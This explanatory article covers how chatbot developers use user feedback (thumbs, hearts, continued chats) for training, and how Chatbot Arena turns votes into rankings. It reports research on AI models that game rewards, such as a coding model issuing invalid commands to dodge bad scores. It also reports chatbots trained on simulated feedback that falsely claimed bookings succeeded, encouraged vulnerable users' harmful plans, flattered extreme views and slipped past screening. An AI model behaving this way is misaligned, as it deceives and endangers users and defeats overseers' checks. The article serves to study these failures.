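# Deployed users as raters: thumbs feedback and Chatbot Arena votes

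## How a click or a vote becomes a training signal or a ranking

Companies that build chatbots can learn which answers people prefer by paying raters to compare answers under written guidelines. They can also collect production feedback, which is the reactions of people already using the product. These reactions include a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart emoji, a choice between two answers shown side by side, and what the person does next. Public voting sites collect similar data. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site uses the votes to rank the models.

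Production feedback is plentiful, and it comes from people who wanted the answer. But these people decide whether to click, nobody screens or instructs them, and companies publish very little about who they are. When a company says that users prefer its new model, it has added up the reactions of a particular set of people. Readers need to know who those people are and what their reactions measure to interpret the claim.

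### Training on human judgements

A chatbot begins as a language model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. This model writes fluently but often doesn't do what the user asked. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

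The work starts with fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them. Then, for each of about 33,000 other prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. For each pair, training pushes down the quantity

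loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ the other answer and r the score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. It also gives the scores a definite meaning: a gap of zero corresponds to a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first answer, and a gap of one to about 73%.

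The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human reads these answers, so any quirk the reward model picked up from its raters shapes the chatbot directly. The chatbot may also raise its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose, which engineers call reward hacking. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as.

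For InstructGPT, contractors judged answers to prompts that came mostly from users. Companies have since begun to use users' judgements too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on many reward signals at once, each with its own weight, and considers, among other things, whether users like the answers. An update in April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

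### Where users' reactions come in

A side-by-side choice can be used directly in this method because it has the same form as a contractor's comparison. A thumb or a heart takes more work because it rates a single answer without comparing it to another. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta labelled each of the chatbot's messages 1 if a user had put a heart on it and 0 if not, then trained a classifier to predict the probability of a heart. They used that probability as a reward signal. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so nearly all the zeros are messages the user did not judge.

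In a side-by-side comparison, the same person judges both answers to the same question, so a generous or grumpy rater affects both sides alike. When users rate single answers, the thumbs rate depends partly on who was asking and what they asked about. Han and colleagues saw hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI, so most of the classifier's examples of success come from those kinds of conversation.

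Users' reactions can also influence a product without being used for training. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and compares thumbs feedback, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. It considers the results when deciding whether to release the new version.

Thumbs, hearts and votes are explicit feedback because the user means to express an opinion. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer reads as an opinion, such as continuing the chat, rephrasing the question or coming back the next day. (Han and colleagues use "implicit" more loosely and count hearts too.) The main attraction of implicit feedback is that it covers many more interactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions, and that model handles over 400 million requests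 a day. For Composer, the company's coding model, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they track whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. They can ship a retrained version as often as every five hours.

Implicit feedback covers more interactions than explicit feedback but is harder to interpret, especially in ordinary conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined chat logs from the site behind Chatbot Arena and from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to GPT models in return for their logs. Users rephrased their requests, pointed out errors or asked for missing detail, but seldom offered praise. On WildChat, praise tended to follow good, specific prompts. In the logs from the voting site, it followed the worst prompts,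 and the researchers found many users there praising the model to keep it going while they tried to talk it past its safety rules. Training on praise from that site would therefore reward some of the answers a developer least wants.

A complaint may reflect only one user's preference. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has corrected the model, but someone else making the same request may want meat. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to sort real complaints and found that only 47.9% pointed to something that should change for everyone who asks the same question.

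The two teams disagree about how useful the remaining signal is. Liu and colleagues trained a model on answers rewritten to address users' complaints, and it improved on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute much of the earlier disappointment to the automatic judges that researchers use to compare answers. In their experiment on real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when given the user's complaint and 70% of the time without it. A small model's rates were 53% and 26%. Yet when only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred that answer in just 34% to 54% of cases. The fix rates may be unreliable too, because they come from an automatic check that agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations. The check agreed well in a companion experiment with planted errors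 and simulated complaints, where feedback also helped. Complaints do seem to hold information that models cannot supply for themselves, but these results don't show whether the users who complain resemble other users.

### Paid raters and unpaid ones

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They screened candidates with a test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. The contractors worked from written instructions and took hard cases to the researchers in a shared chat room. The instructions told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluations. Even with this guidance, contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

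Nineteen of the labelers answered a voluntary survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, has a similar survey of 21 labelers, who were more likely to be white and American. The surveys are tiny, but they show that within two years the same company learned "human preferences" from two rather different groups. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their labelers, under instructions the researchers wrote, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

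Paid rating is an imperfect benchmark, and working conditions vary widely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 US data workers, a broader category than people who compare chatbot answers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had inadequate training. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor and Surge that recruit lawyers, bankers and programmers to train and evaluate models, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour.

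Users who give production feedback have no recruiter, guidelines or wage, and they usually fill in no survey. OpenAI describes the people in its A/B test of the April 2025 update only as a "small number" of users. This feedback still has an advantage, because users know what they wanted. A contractor has to guess it from the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess could be wrong. Han and colleagues base their case for user feedback on this point, arguing that trained annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. However, the feedback reflects only the priorities of the users who choose to give it.

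### What self-selection does to an approval rate

A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let p be the share of users who are satisfied with an answer. Satisfied users click thumbs-up at rate a, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down at rate b. Then

observed approval = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users click thumbs up while 4% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down. Out of 1,000 users, the 700 satisfied ones leave 7 thumbs up and the 300 dissatisfied ones leave 12 thumbs down. The dashboard shows 37% approval (7 of 19 clicks), even though 70% of users were satisfied.

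More clicks will not help, because the company cannot see the ratio of b to a. It would also get 37% if 37% of users were satisfied and everyone clicked equally often, or if 90% were satisfied and unhappy users were about 15 times as likely to click.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), working at Cisco, cite an earlier filing on their method that describes a deployed system with 34% observed approval and an estimated true quality of 83%. By the formula above, a gap that large requires dissatisfied users to click more than nine times as often as satisfied ones. In a more instructive set of simulations, they took a public dataset, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and hid most of the scores in a biased way. The plain average of the remaining scores missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction missed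 by 4 to 13 points, but only when they gave it rough prior information about response rates. Without that information, the Bayesian versions they tried missed by 22 to 33 points.

The bias can also make a product look better than it is. If the invented click rates are swapped, so that 4% of happy users click and 1% of unhappy ones do, approval comes out at 90%. Online shopping has examples of bias in both directions. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) notes that reviews on most platforms cluster at the positive end of the scale. But in the 238,809 shop reviews analyzed in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016), customers who wrote unprompted gave far more one- and two-star ratings than customers who wrote in response to an email.

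A developer can use observed approval to compare two versions of a chatbot as long as the click rates stay the same, because the same bias then affects both. With a and b fixed, a higher p always produces higher observed approval. But an update can change the click rates. Suppose a warmer tone leaves satisfaction at 70% but makes satisfied users slightly more likely to react, so that a rises from 1% to 1.5%. Observed approval then rises from 37% to 47%.

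Models can also learn to exploit gaps in the data used to score them. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its software tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded case could not earn it a bad score. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

### From votes to a ranking

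Chatbot Arena's founders chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to a common grading scale, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain. To get from votes to a ranking they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength score. On the familiar 400-point scale, if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

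P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two chatbots with equal ratings have an even chance of winning. If chatbot A leads by 100 points, it wins about 64% of the time, and if it leads by 400, it wins ten times for every loss. These chances follow the same logistic curve as in the reward model, applied to whole chatbots instead of single answers. The site's software computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues use natural-logarithm units, so their scores must be multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to get points.

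The formula includes a rating for each model but no term for the voter. Suppose one group of voters prefers A to B 60% of the time, and a second group prefers B to A 70% of the time. These numbers are also illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any set of voters whose preferences differ.

| Share of votes from group 1 | Votes won by A | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | +70 |
| 80% | 54% | +28 |
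| 50% | 45% | −35 |
| 0% | 30% | −147 |

With an 80/20 mix of votes from groups 1 and 2, A leads by about 28 points, and with a 50/50 mix it trails by about 35, although neither the models nor anybody's tastes have changed. A falls behind when group 1's share of the votes drops below two thirds. A larger sample would only make the estimate of A's win rate, 54% or 45%, more precise. The formula counts votes rather than people, so the mix depends on how often people vote as well as on who turns up. If members of group 2 vote four times as often as members of group 1, an audience split 80/20 produces votes split 50/50.

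## Early chatbots trained on their users' reactions, 2018 to 2024

The idea of learning from users is older than ChatGPT. A product in daily use generates reactions at no extra cost, and a chatbot has most of its conversations after its developers have finished training it. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at eBay, Meta and the chatbot company Chai Research tried to use these reactions to improve their systems. Users' explicit ratings proved hard to learn from directly, and the more successful attempts relied on paid raters or on what users did next. By 2024, researchers also worried that a model trained to please its users might learn to manipulate them.

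### Star ratings and clicks at eBay

eBay translates product titles by machine so that people can shop in their own language. On its Spanish site, shoppers could hover over a translated title, read the English original and give the translation one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, analyzed about 148,000 of these ratings and tried to train the translation system on them.

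The ratings were high, with half of the titles getting five stars. Three bilingual annotators rescored 1,000 of the titles, and their scores had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). The annotators also agreed poorly with one another, so the task itself was part of the problem. Most titles are strings of keywords, and it is hard to say how good a translation of "Universal 4in1 Dual USB Car Charger" is. The shoppers also saw only the instruction "rate this translation", with no explanation of what three, four or five stars meant, and the researchers could not rule out that some of them were rating the photo, the product or the whole purchase.

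Training on the star ratings did not improve the translation system. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The original system scored 28.4, and training on either the real ratings or randomized ones gave 28.2. The team then trained the system to imitate only the translations with five stars, which raised the score to 34.4. Training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2, so the ratings accounted for little of the gain. The original system had not been trained on product titles, and training on almost any titles helped.

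Clicks worked better. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title in the results, the team stored the click with the search. It then rewarded the system for translating titles with the words shoppers had typed. For example, someone who searches for "candado" (padlock) should see that word rather than "cerradura" (lock). The translated titles contained 68% of the search words, compared with 63% for a system trained on the same titles without this reward. BLEU barely changed, from 34.4 to 34.5. The system did learn from the clicks, but its clearest gain was on a measure very close to the reward itself.

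### A chatbot that asked for corrections

A developer can see from a low rating that an answer was bad, but not what a good one would look like. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot at Stanford and Facebook that asked users for better answers. After each user message, a classifier estimated how satisfied the user was. If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot continued the conversation and saved the message as an example of how people talk. If not, it wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the reply as a correction.

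The classifier worked because unhappy users tend to show it in their messages, such as "What are you talking about?". Trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of mistakes it caught with the share of its alarms that were right. A method that asked for help whenever the chatbot's confidence in its own reply was low scored 0.56 at best.

The researchers tested the chatbot by having it pick the right reply from 20 candidates. A version trained on 20,000 examples of people chatting with each other was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 saved messages and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. The benefit shrank when ordinary training data was plentiful. A version that started with 131,000 examples improved only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Each correction helped about three times as much as an ordinary message. Training the chatbot on its own replies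 cut accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when the classifier judged that users had liked them.

The "users" in this study were crowdworkers paid to chat. The results show that corrections are useful but give little evidence about whether unpaid users would bother to write them.

The experiment also covered no more than two rounds of collecting feedback and retraining. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a similar loop for up to a simulated year, using small language models that learned every night from the day's work. On an online shopping test, models that chose their own lessons improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also built a separate classifier that picked lessons from the simulated shoppers' reactions. One version misclassified polite thanks as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed. A stricter version first checked whether the shopper had given a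 clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best achievable level for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of models that judged themselves. Hancock and colleagues' gains may therefore not last under continual retraining, although very small models and simulated shoppers are a weak basis for predictions about large products.

### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

In August 2022 Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *BlenderBot 3* that they wanted the public involved because paying crowdworkers does not scale, and crowdworkers may not care about the same things as people who choose to chat. Each message from the chatbot had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic", "nonsensical" or "rude". The chatbot then apologized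 and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

The launch version had already learned from feedback, but the feedback came from crowdworkers. In the preparatory experiments, the older BlenderBot 2 gave good answers 33% of the time. Training on written comments raised the figure to 37%, which supports Hancock and colleagues' finding. Training on corrections to the step that had gone wrong, such as a badly worded web search, raised it to 42%.

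A small advertising campaign brought in the first members of the public. They liked 4% of the messages from the largest version of the chatbot and disliked about 3%. Crowdworkers then judged a sample of rated messages from a smaller version, and agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The gap between those figures means little, because a message counted as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. The crowdworkers also rated 31% of the users' own messages as poor, and 42% of those poor messages were rude or inappropriate.

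Some visitors were there to make trouble. Microsoft had the same problem in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that some users deliberately taught to behave badly. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues looked for a way to learn from the "helpers" while ignoring the "trolls". They built a test in which a classifier learns from user-supplied labels which messages are offensive. With honest users, the classifier mislabeled 4% of new messages. When half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it mislabeled 31%.

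The best filter worked in three steps:

1. Split the labeled messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on all the others and have it predict the labels.
2. Compare the predictions with the labels that users gave, and discard everything from any user who disagrees too often.
3. Among the users who remain, discard the individual labels that disagree.

This brought the error rate down to 12%. Knowing exactly which labels were false would have brought it to 8%. Filters that processed each message separately, without considering who sent it, got no lower than 19%. A user's record is informative because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly.

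The filter failed against what the researchers called gaslight trolls, who send only subtly offensive messages and mark every one as safe. It raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. The trolls in these tests were also synthetic. The researchers had only 527 messages of real data, from BlenderBot 3, and used them to test spotting bad messages from users rather than dishonest thumbs feedback. Looking at a user's whole record helped with that task too.

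The filter treats frequent disagreement with the majority as a sign of bad faith. That is reasonable when users judge whether a message is offensive and most people would give the same answer. But when users choose which answer they prefer, the filter can't distinguish a sincere user with unusual tastes from a troll.

### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, built the next version, BlenderBot 3x, using 227,000 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months of public use. In that time 31% of users clicked a thumb at least once, and more than 4% of the chatbot's messages received one, compared with the 0.1% of messages that received a heart in Meta's later product. A banner on the BlenderBot page told visitors that the system had flaws and that their feedback could help fix them, which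 may have made them more willing to click.

Publicity heavily influenced who used the chatbot. People who came through advertisements before the launch were mostly well behaved. After the launch made the news, many visitors wanted to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive. Around 30% of participants had adversarial or toxic conversations, by the team's rough definition.

The thumbs carried information, and dislikes carried more than likes. Crowdworkers rated 90% of the liked messages as good, compared with 83% of the messages that nobody had rated, so a like added little. They rated as good only 38% of the messages that users had marked "off topic". However, they saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages marked "nonsensical".

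Xu and colleagues trained several reward models to predict whether a message was good. One trained on about 94,000 thumbs ratings was right 80.7% of the time. Filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%, a much smaller gain than in the tests with synthetic trolls. One trained on about 23,000 labels from paid crowdworkers, a quarter as many, reached 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The comparison favors the crowdworker labels because crowdworkers also supplied the test's correct answers.

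Training the chatbot directly on the thumbs ratings brought no significant improvement, much as at eBay. The ratings became useful once the team trained a reward model on them and had it label all of the chatbot's messages, including those that nobody had rated. In trials with a small version of the chatbot, this raised the share of replies that the team's best reward model scored as good from 83.3% to 89.5%. Adding crowdworker labels and safety data to the reward model's training raised the share further, to 90.4%.

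For the full-size chatbot, the team used the reward model with all of these sources and went through three rounds of training. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new chatbot's replies as good, up from 85.3%. Members of the public also preferred it:

| | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a thumbs-up | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Messages with a thumbs-down | 1.63% | 1.40% |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs | 57% | 71% |

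The last row follows from the first two. People also clicked more often, on 4.9% of messages instead of 3.8%, so some of the rise in approval may reflect a greater willingness to react. The crowdworkers rated every reply, so their ratings don't have this problem. Those ratings are good evidence that the whole procedure worked, but they don't separate the effect of the public's thumbs from that of the paid labels. Meta later experimented with emoji reactions and other signals, but Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, still found them noisy and relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences.

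### Rewarding conversations that continue

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, by the company's researchers (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), argued that such a chatbot is meant to entertain, and that users' behavior already shows whether it does, without thumbs ratings. In the simplest version of the method, a reply counted as a success if the user sent another message and as a failure if the conversation ended there. Another version counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button for a new one.

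The team trained a small reward model to predict these outcomes but did not retrain the chatbot. At each turn the chatbot wrote four replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score. Results improved steadily with more training data, and with 12 million examples, conversations were about 51% longer than without the reward model.

A 30-day A/B test compared three goals for the reward model. The figures are changes relative to a chatbot without one.

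| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. A company might call both long conversations and repeat visits "engagement", but one evidently doesn't guarantee the other. People may keep typing because a reply delights them, or because it confused them and they want clarification. Length also depends on factors other than wording. Adding one second of delay made conversations 3% shorter.

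Chai also asked for star ratings on 5% of replies. Users gave the top score of four stars 84.3% of the time and one star 1.6% of the time. A reward model trained to favor four-star replies produced no clear change in conversation length. Models trained to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, far less than models trained on behavior. As at eBay, people's actions were a better guide than their stars. Here too, however, the measure of success was close to the reward, so a model trained on which replies keep people talking should be expected to lengthen conversations.

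These are large experiments on real users, with at least 10,000 people in each group of the retention tests, and they leave little doubt that the method raises engagement. They did not measure whether people were better off, so a lonely user who spent more hours with an artificial friend counted as a success whether or not those hours helped.

### Training on users who can be manipulated

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that human preference data partly reward agreement with the user. A reward model trained on such data can therefore favor sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the study as also giving some evidence that RLHF contributes to sycophancy in chatbots. Wen and colleagues (2024) found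 that RLHF can also lead models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions.

Williams and colleagues asked what would happen if a developer trained directly on users' thumbs. Doing this to real people could hurt them, so the team simulated the users. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta with safety training, and repeated a simple cycle:

1. Another language model plays the users, who open conversations from a pool of about 128,000 starting points.
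2. The chatbot replies, and the simulated users rate how satisfied they are.
3. The best-rated conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely, and the new chatbot goes back to step 1.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs because it can learn from single replies marked good or bad.

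The team chose four situations in which it expected trouble. In each one, at first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behavior:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- **Booking.** Users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of the trip.
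- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If they did, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers.
- **Politics.** Users' questions gave away their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Safety training had made most of them rare at the start, so the chatbot found them through small random variations in its replies that earned better ratings.

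Not everyone rewards bad advice, especially in therapy, where many people value hard truths, so the team split the therapy users into two groups. Harmful replies could win the approval of the "gameable" users, whose background text hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The text for the other users suggested an independent person, and their feedback did not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while it behaved properly with the rest.

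Such a small group can matter if the chatbot can recognize its members. Suppose a harmful reply gains g in reward with a gameable user and loses l with anyone else. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, harmful replies increase average reward only when 0.02g is greater than 0.98l, so the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. If it can tell the groups apart, it can give harmful replies to the 2% and good ones to the rest. Any gain is then enough, and the majority's feedback no longer protects the minority. The problem is also harder to find, because a developer who reads a random sample of conversations will mostly see good replies.

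The team tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training throughout did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the screening model missed. The manipulative chatbots also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers let the chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied, much of that reasoning consisted of excuses for the behavior that training had rewarded.

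Later evidence supports parts of this. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward based on thumbs feedback, brought sycophancy into a widely used product, though the model flattered users in general rather than targeting a vulnerable few. Kongsilp found a parallel to the booking result in a customer service test where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their task. The system classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting the feedback more carefully couldn't have fixed this, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed.

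A simulation can safely show that a training method will find and exploit a weakness if one exists. Researchers also know exactly which simulated users are vulnerable, which no company knows about its real customers. But Williams and colleagues created the weakness themselves when they told the simulated users how to react, chose situations likely to cause problems, and had clues about gullibility written into the text. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so no user had time to regret a decision and change the rating. Commercial training also combines many rewards, which might weaken the effect of any one of them.

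They reply that the argument requires only that a few real users reward harmful answers and can be recognized from what they write. That seems plausible, but only data from people can settle it. The 2% was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many users are vulnerable.

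## How Chatbot Arena turned visitors' votes into a ranking, 2023 to 2024

In May 2023, LMSYS, a research group from UC Berkeley and partner universities, asked the public to compare chatbots on a site called Chatbot Arena. The group had just released its own chatbot, Vicuna, and needed a way to compare it with the other open models that were appearing every week. Most existing tests used fixed questions with known answers. That method doesn't work for grading a poem or a travel plan, and models may have seen the questions during training. On Chatbot Arena, visitors wrote the questions and judged the answers.

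In the site's launch post, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking after about a week, with Vicuna first among nine models on the basis of 4,700 votes. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### One battle, step by step

1. The visitor accepts terms that allow the site to publish the conversation, then types a prompt. The site doesn't suggest any.
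2. The platform chooses two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them.
3. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models or press one of four buttons, which stand for "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad".
4. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. The visitor can keep chatting, but only votes cast while the names were hidden count.

Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes rest on a single exchange. The site doesn't define "better" or ask visitors for their reasons. One visitor may vote for the more accurate answer and another for the one with the more pleasant tone, and the data doesn't distinguish between these votes.

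Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, unless their replies reveal which models they are. The team therefore used keywords to filter out conversations that named a model or company. Since July 2025 the site has also used a language model to find prompts meant to make a chatbot identify itself, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Such prompts account for less than 4% of votes.

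### The case for letting anyone vote

The founders had good reasons to trust this design. Paid preference data usually comes from a small group. Anthropic's widely used dataset drew on 143 people, and OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Chatbot Arena had 90,000 voters writing in more than 100 languages, and they judged answers to their own questions. The site, later renamed LMArena, adds that unpaid people vote out of interest and that some are specialists whom no labeling firm could hire.

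The prompts are varied and hard to predict. Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic into 600 clusters, the largest of which held about 1% of the prompts. Dunlap, Lu and colleagues examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 in *How Many User Prompts are New?*. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no close match on any earlier day, and less than 1% of all prompts appeared in popular benchmarks. This makes it hard for a developer to raise a model's score by having it memorize prompts.

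Outsiders can also check the results, unlike those of a company's internal A/B test, because the team published its software and some of the votes.

This is a strong argument for votes as a fresh, public test of chatbots, but a weaker one for thinking that the voters resemble other users. LMSYS (2024) expected an open site to attract people who accurately reflect the broader population of chatbot users, but an open site can't control who visits. The founders' own paper predicted that the audience would be mainly hobbyists and researchers. The prompts also suggest that some visitors were testing the chatbots with questions they could already answer. Dunlap and colleagues found that many of the repeated prompts were trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", and that these became more common when a new model came out.

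### From Elo to a single fit

At first the site used the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. After each battle, model A's rating changes as follows:

new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. E_A is A's expected result given the two ratings, and K sets how much one battle can change them. With K at 32, a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points, and one that beats an opponent rated 400 points higher gains 29.

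Under this rule, recent votes count for more than older ones. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but most chatbots stay the same once released. The team also found that the ratings were unstable. It tried shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

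The new method assumes that models don't change, but companies can alter a hosted model without notice, so the team began to list dated versions separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that means the older version should win about 57% of the time. Chiang and colleagues suggested three reasons: visitors really did prefer the older version, it had never faced the newer competitors, or the site's visitors and their habits had changed over the summer. They put the March version back online, and it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes. That makes a change of audience less likely as the full explanation, though the founders knew by then that a change in who votes could look like a change in a model.

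Each score has a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. At first, the team calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded votes and recomputing the scores each time. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. In an analysis of 213,576 votes, Chiang and colleagues could place GPT-4-Turbo first and the March version of GPT-4 second. The order was much less certain further down, where Claude 2.1 could have been anywhere from 6th to 18th and Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat anywhere from 14th to 28th. These ranges don't account for how a different audience might vote.

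The platform also has to decide which models to pair. Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and a battle between a very strong model and a very weak one provides little information. The 2024 paper describes a rule that favors the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. Other things being equal, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be chosen as a pair with 1,000. In a simulation based on real votes, estimating the win rates between models to the same precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairing. For the overall scores, the rule needed only slightly fewer votes, 16,400 instead of 17,200. The software gives less weight to votes from pairs that appear often, so that those pairs don't dominate the scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that this reweighting matters even more today because the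 site shows new and leading models more often, partly to please visitors.

### Repeated prompts and suspicious voters

Many newcomers just type "hello", and the reply is little evidence of a chatbot's abilities. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) report in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* that the software kept no more than 25 copies of each of the 1,000 or so most common prompts, which were mostly greetings in various languages. This removed about 8.6% of the votes.

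The team also had a language model check more than a million prompts against seven criteria, such as whether they were specific and whether they required problem-solving. About 20% met at least six, and the team ranked models separately on these "hard prompts". A model's rank depends on what visitors ask as well as on who they are. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, for example, did about as well as the March version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general but fell well below it on the hard ones.

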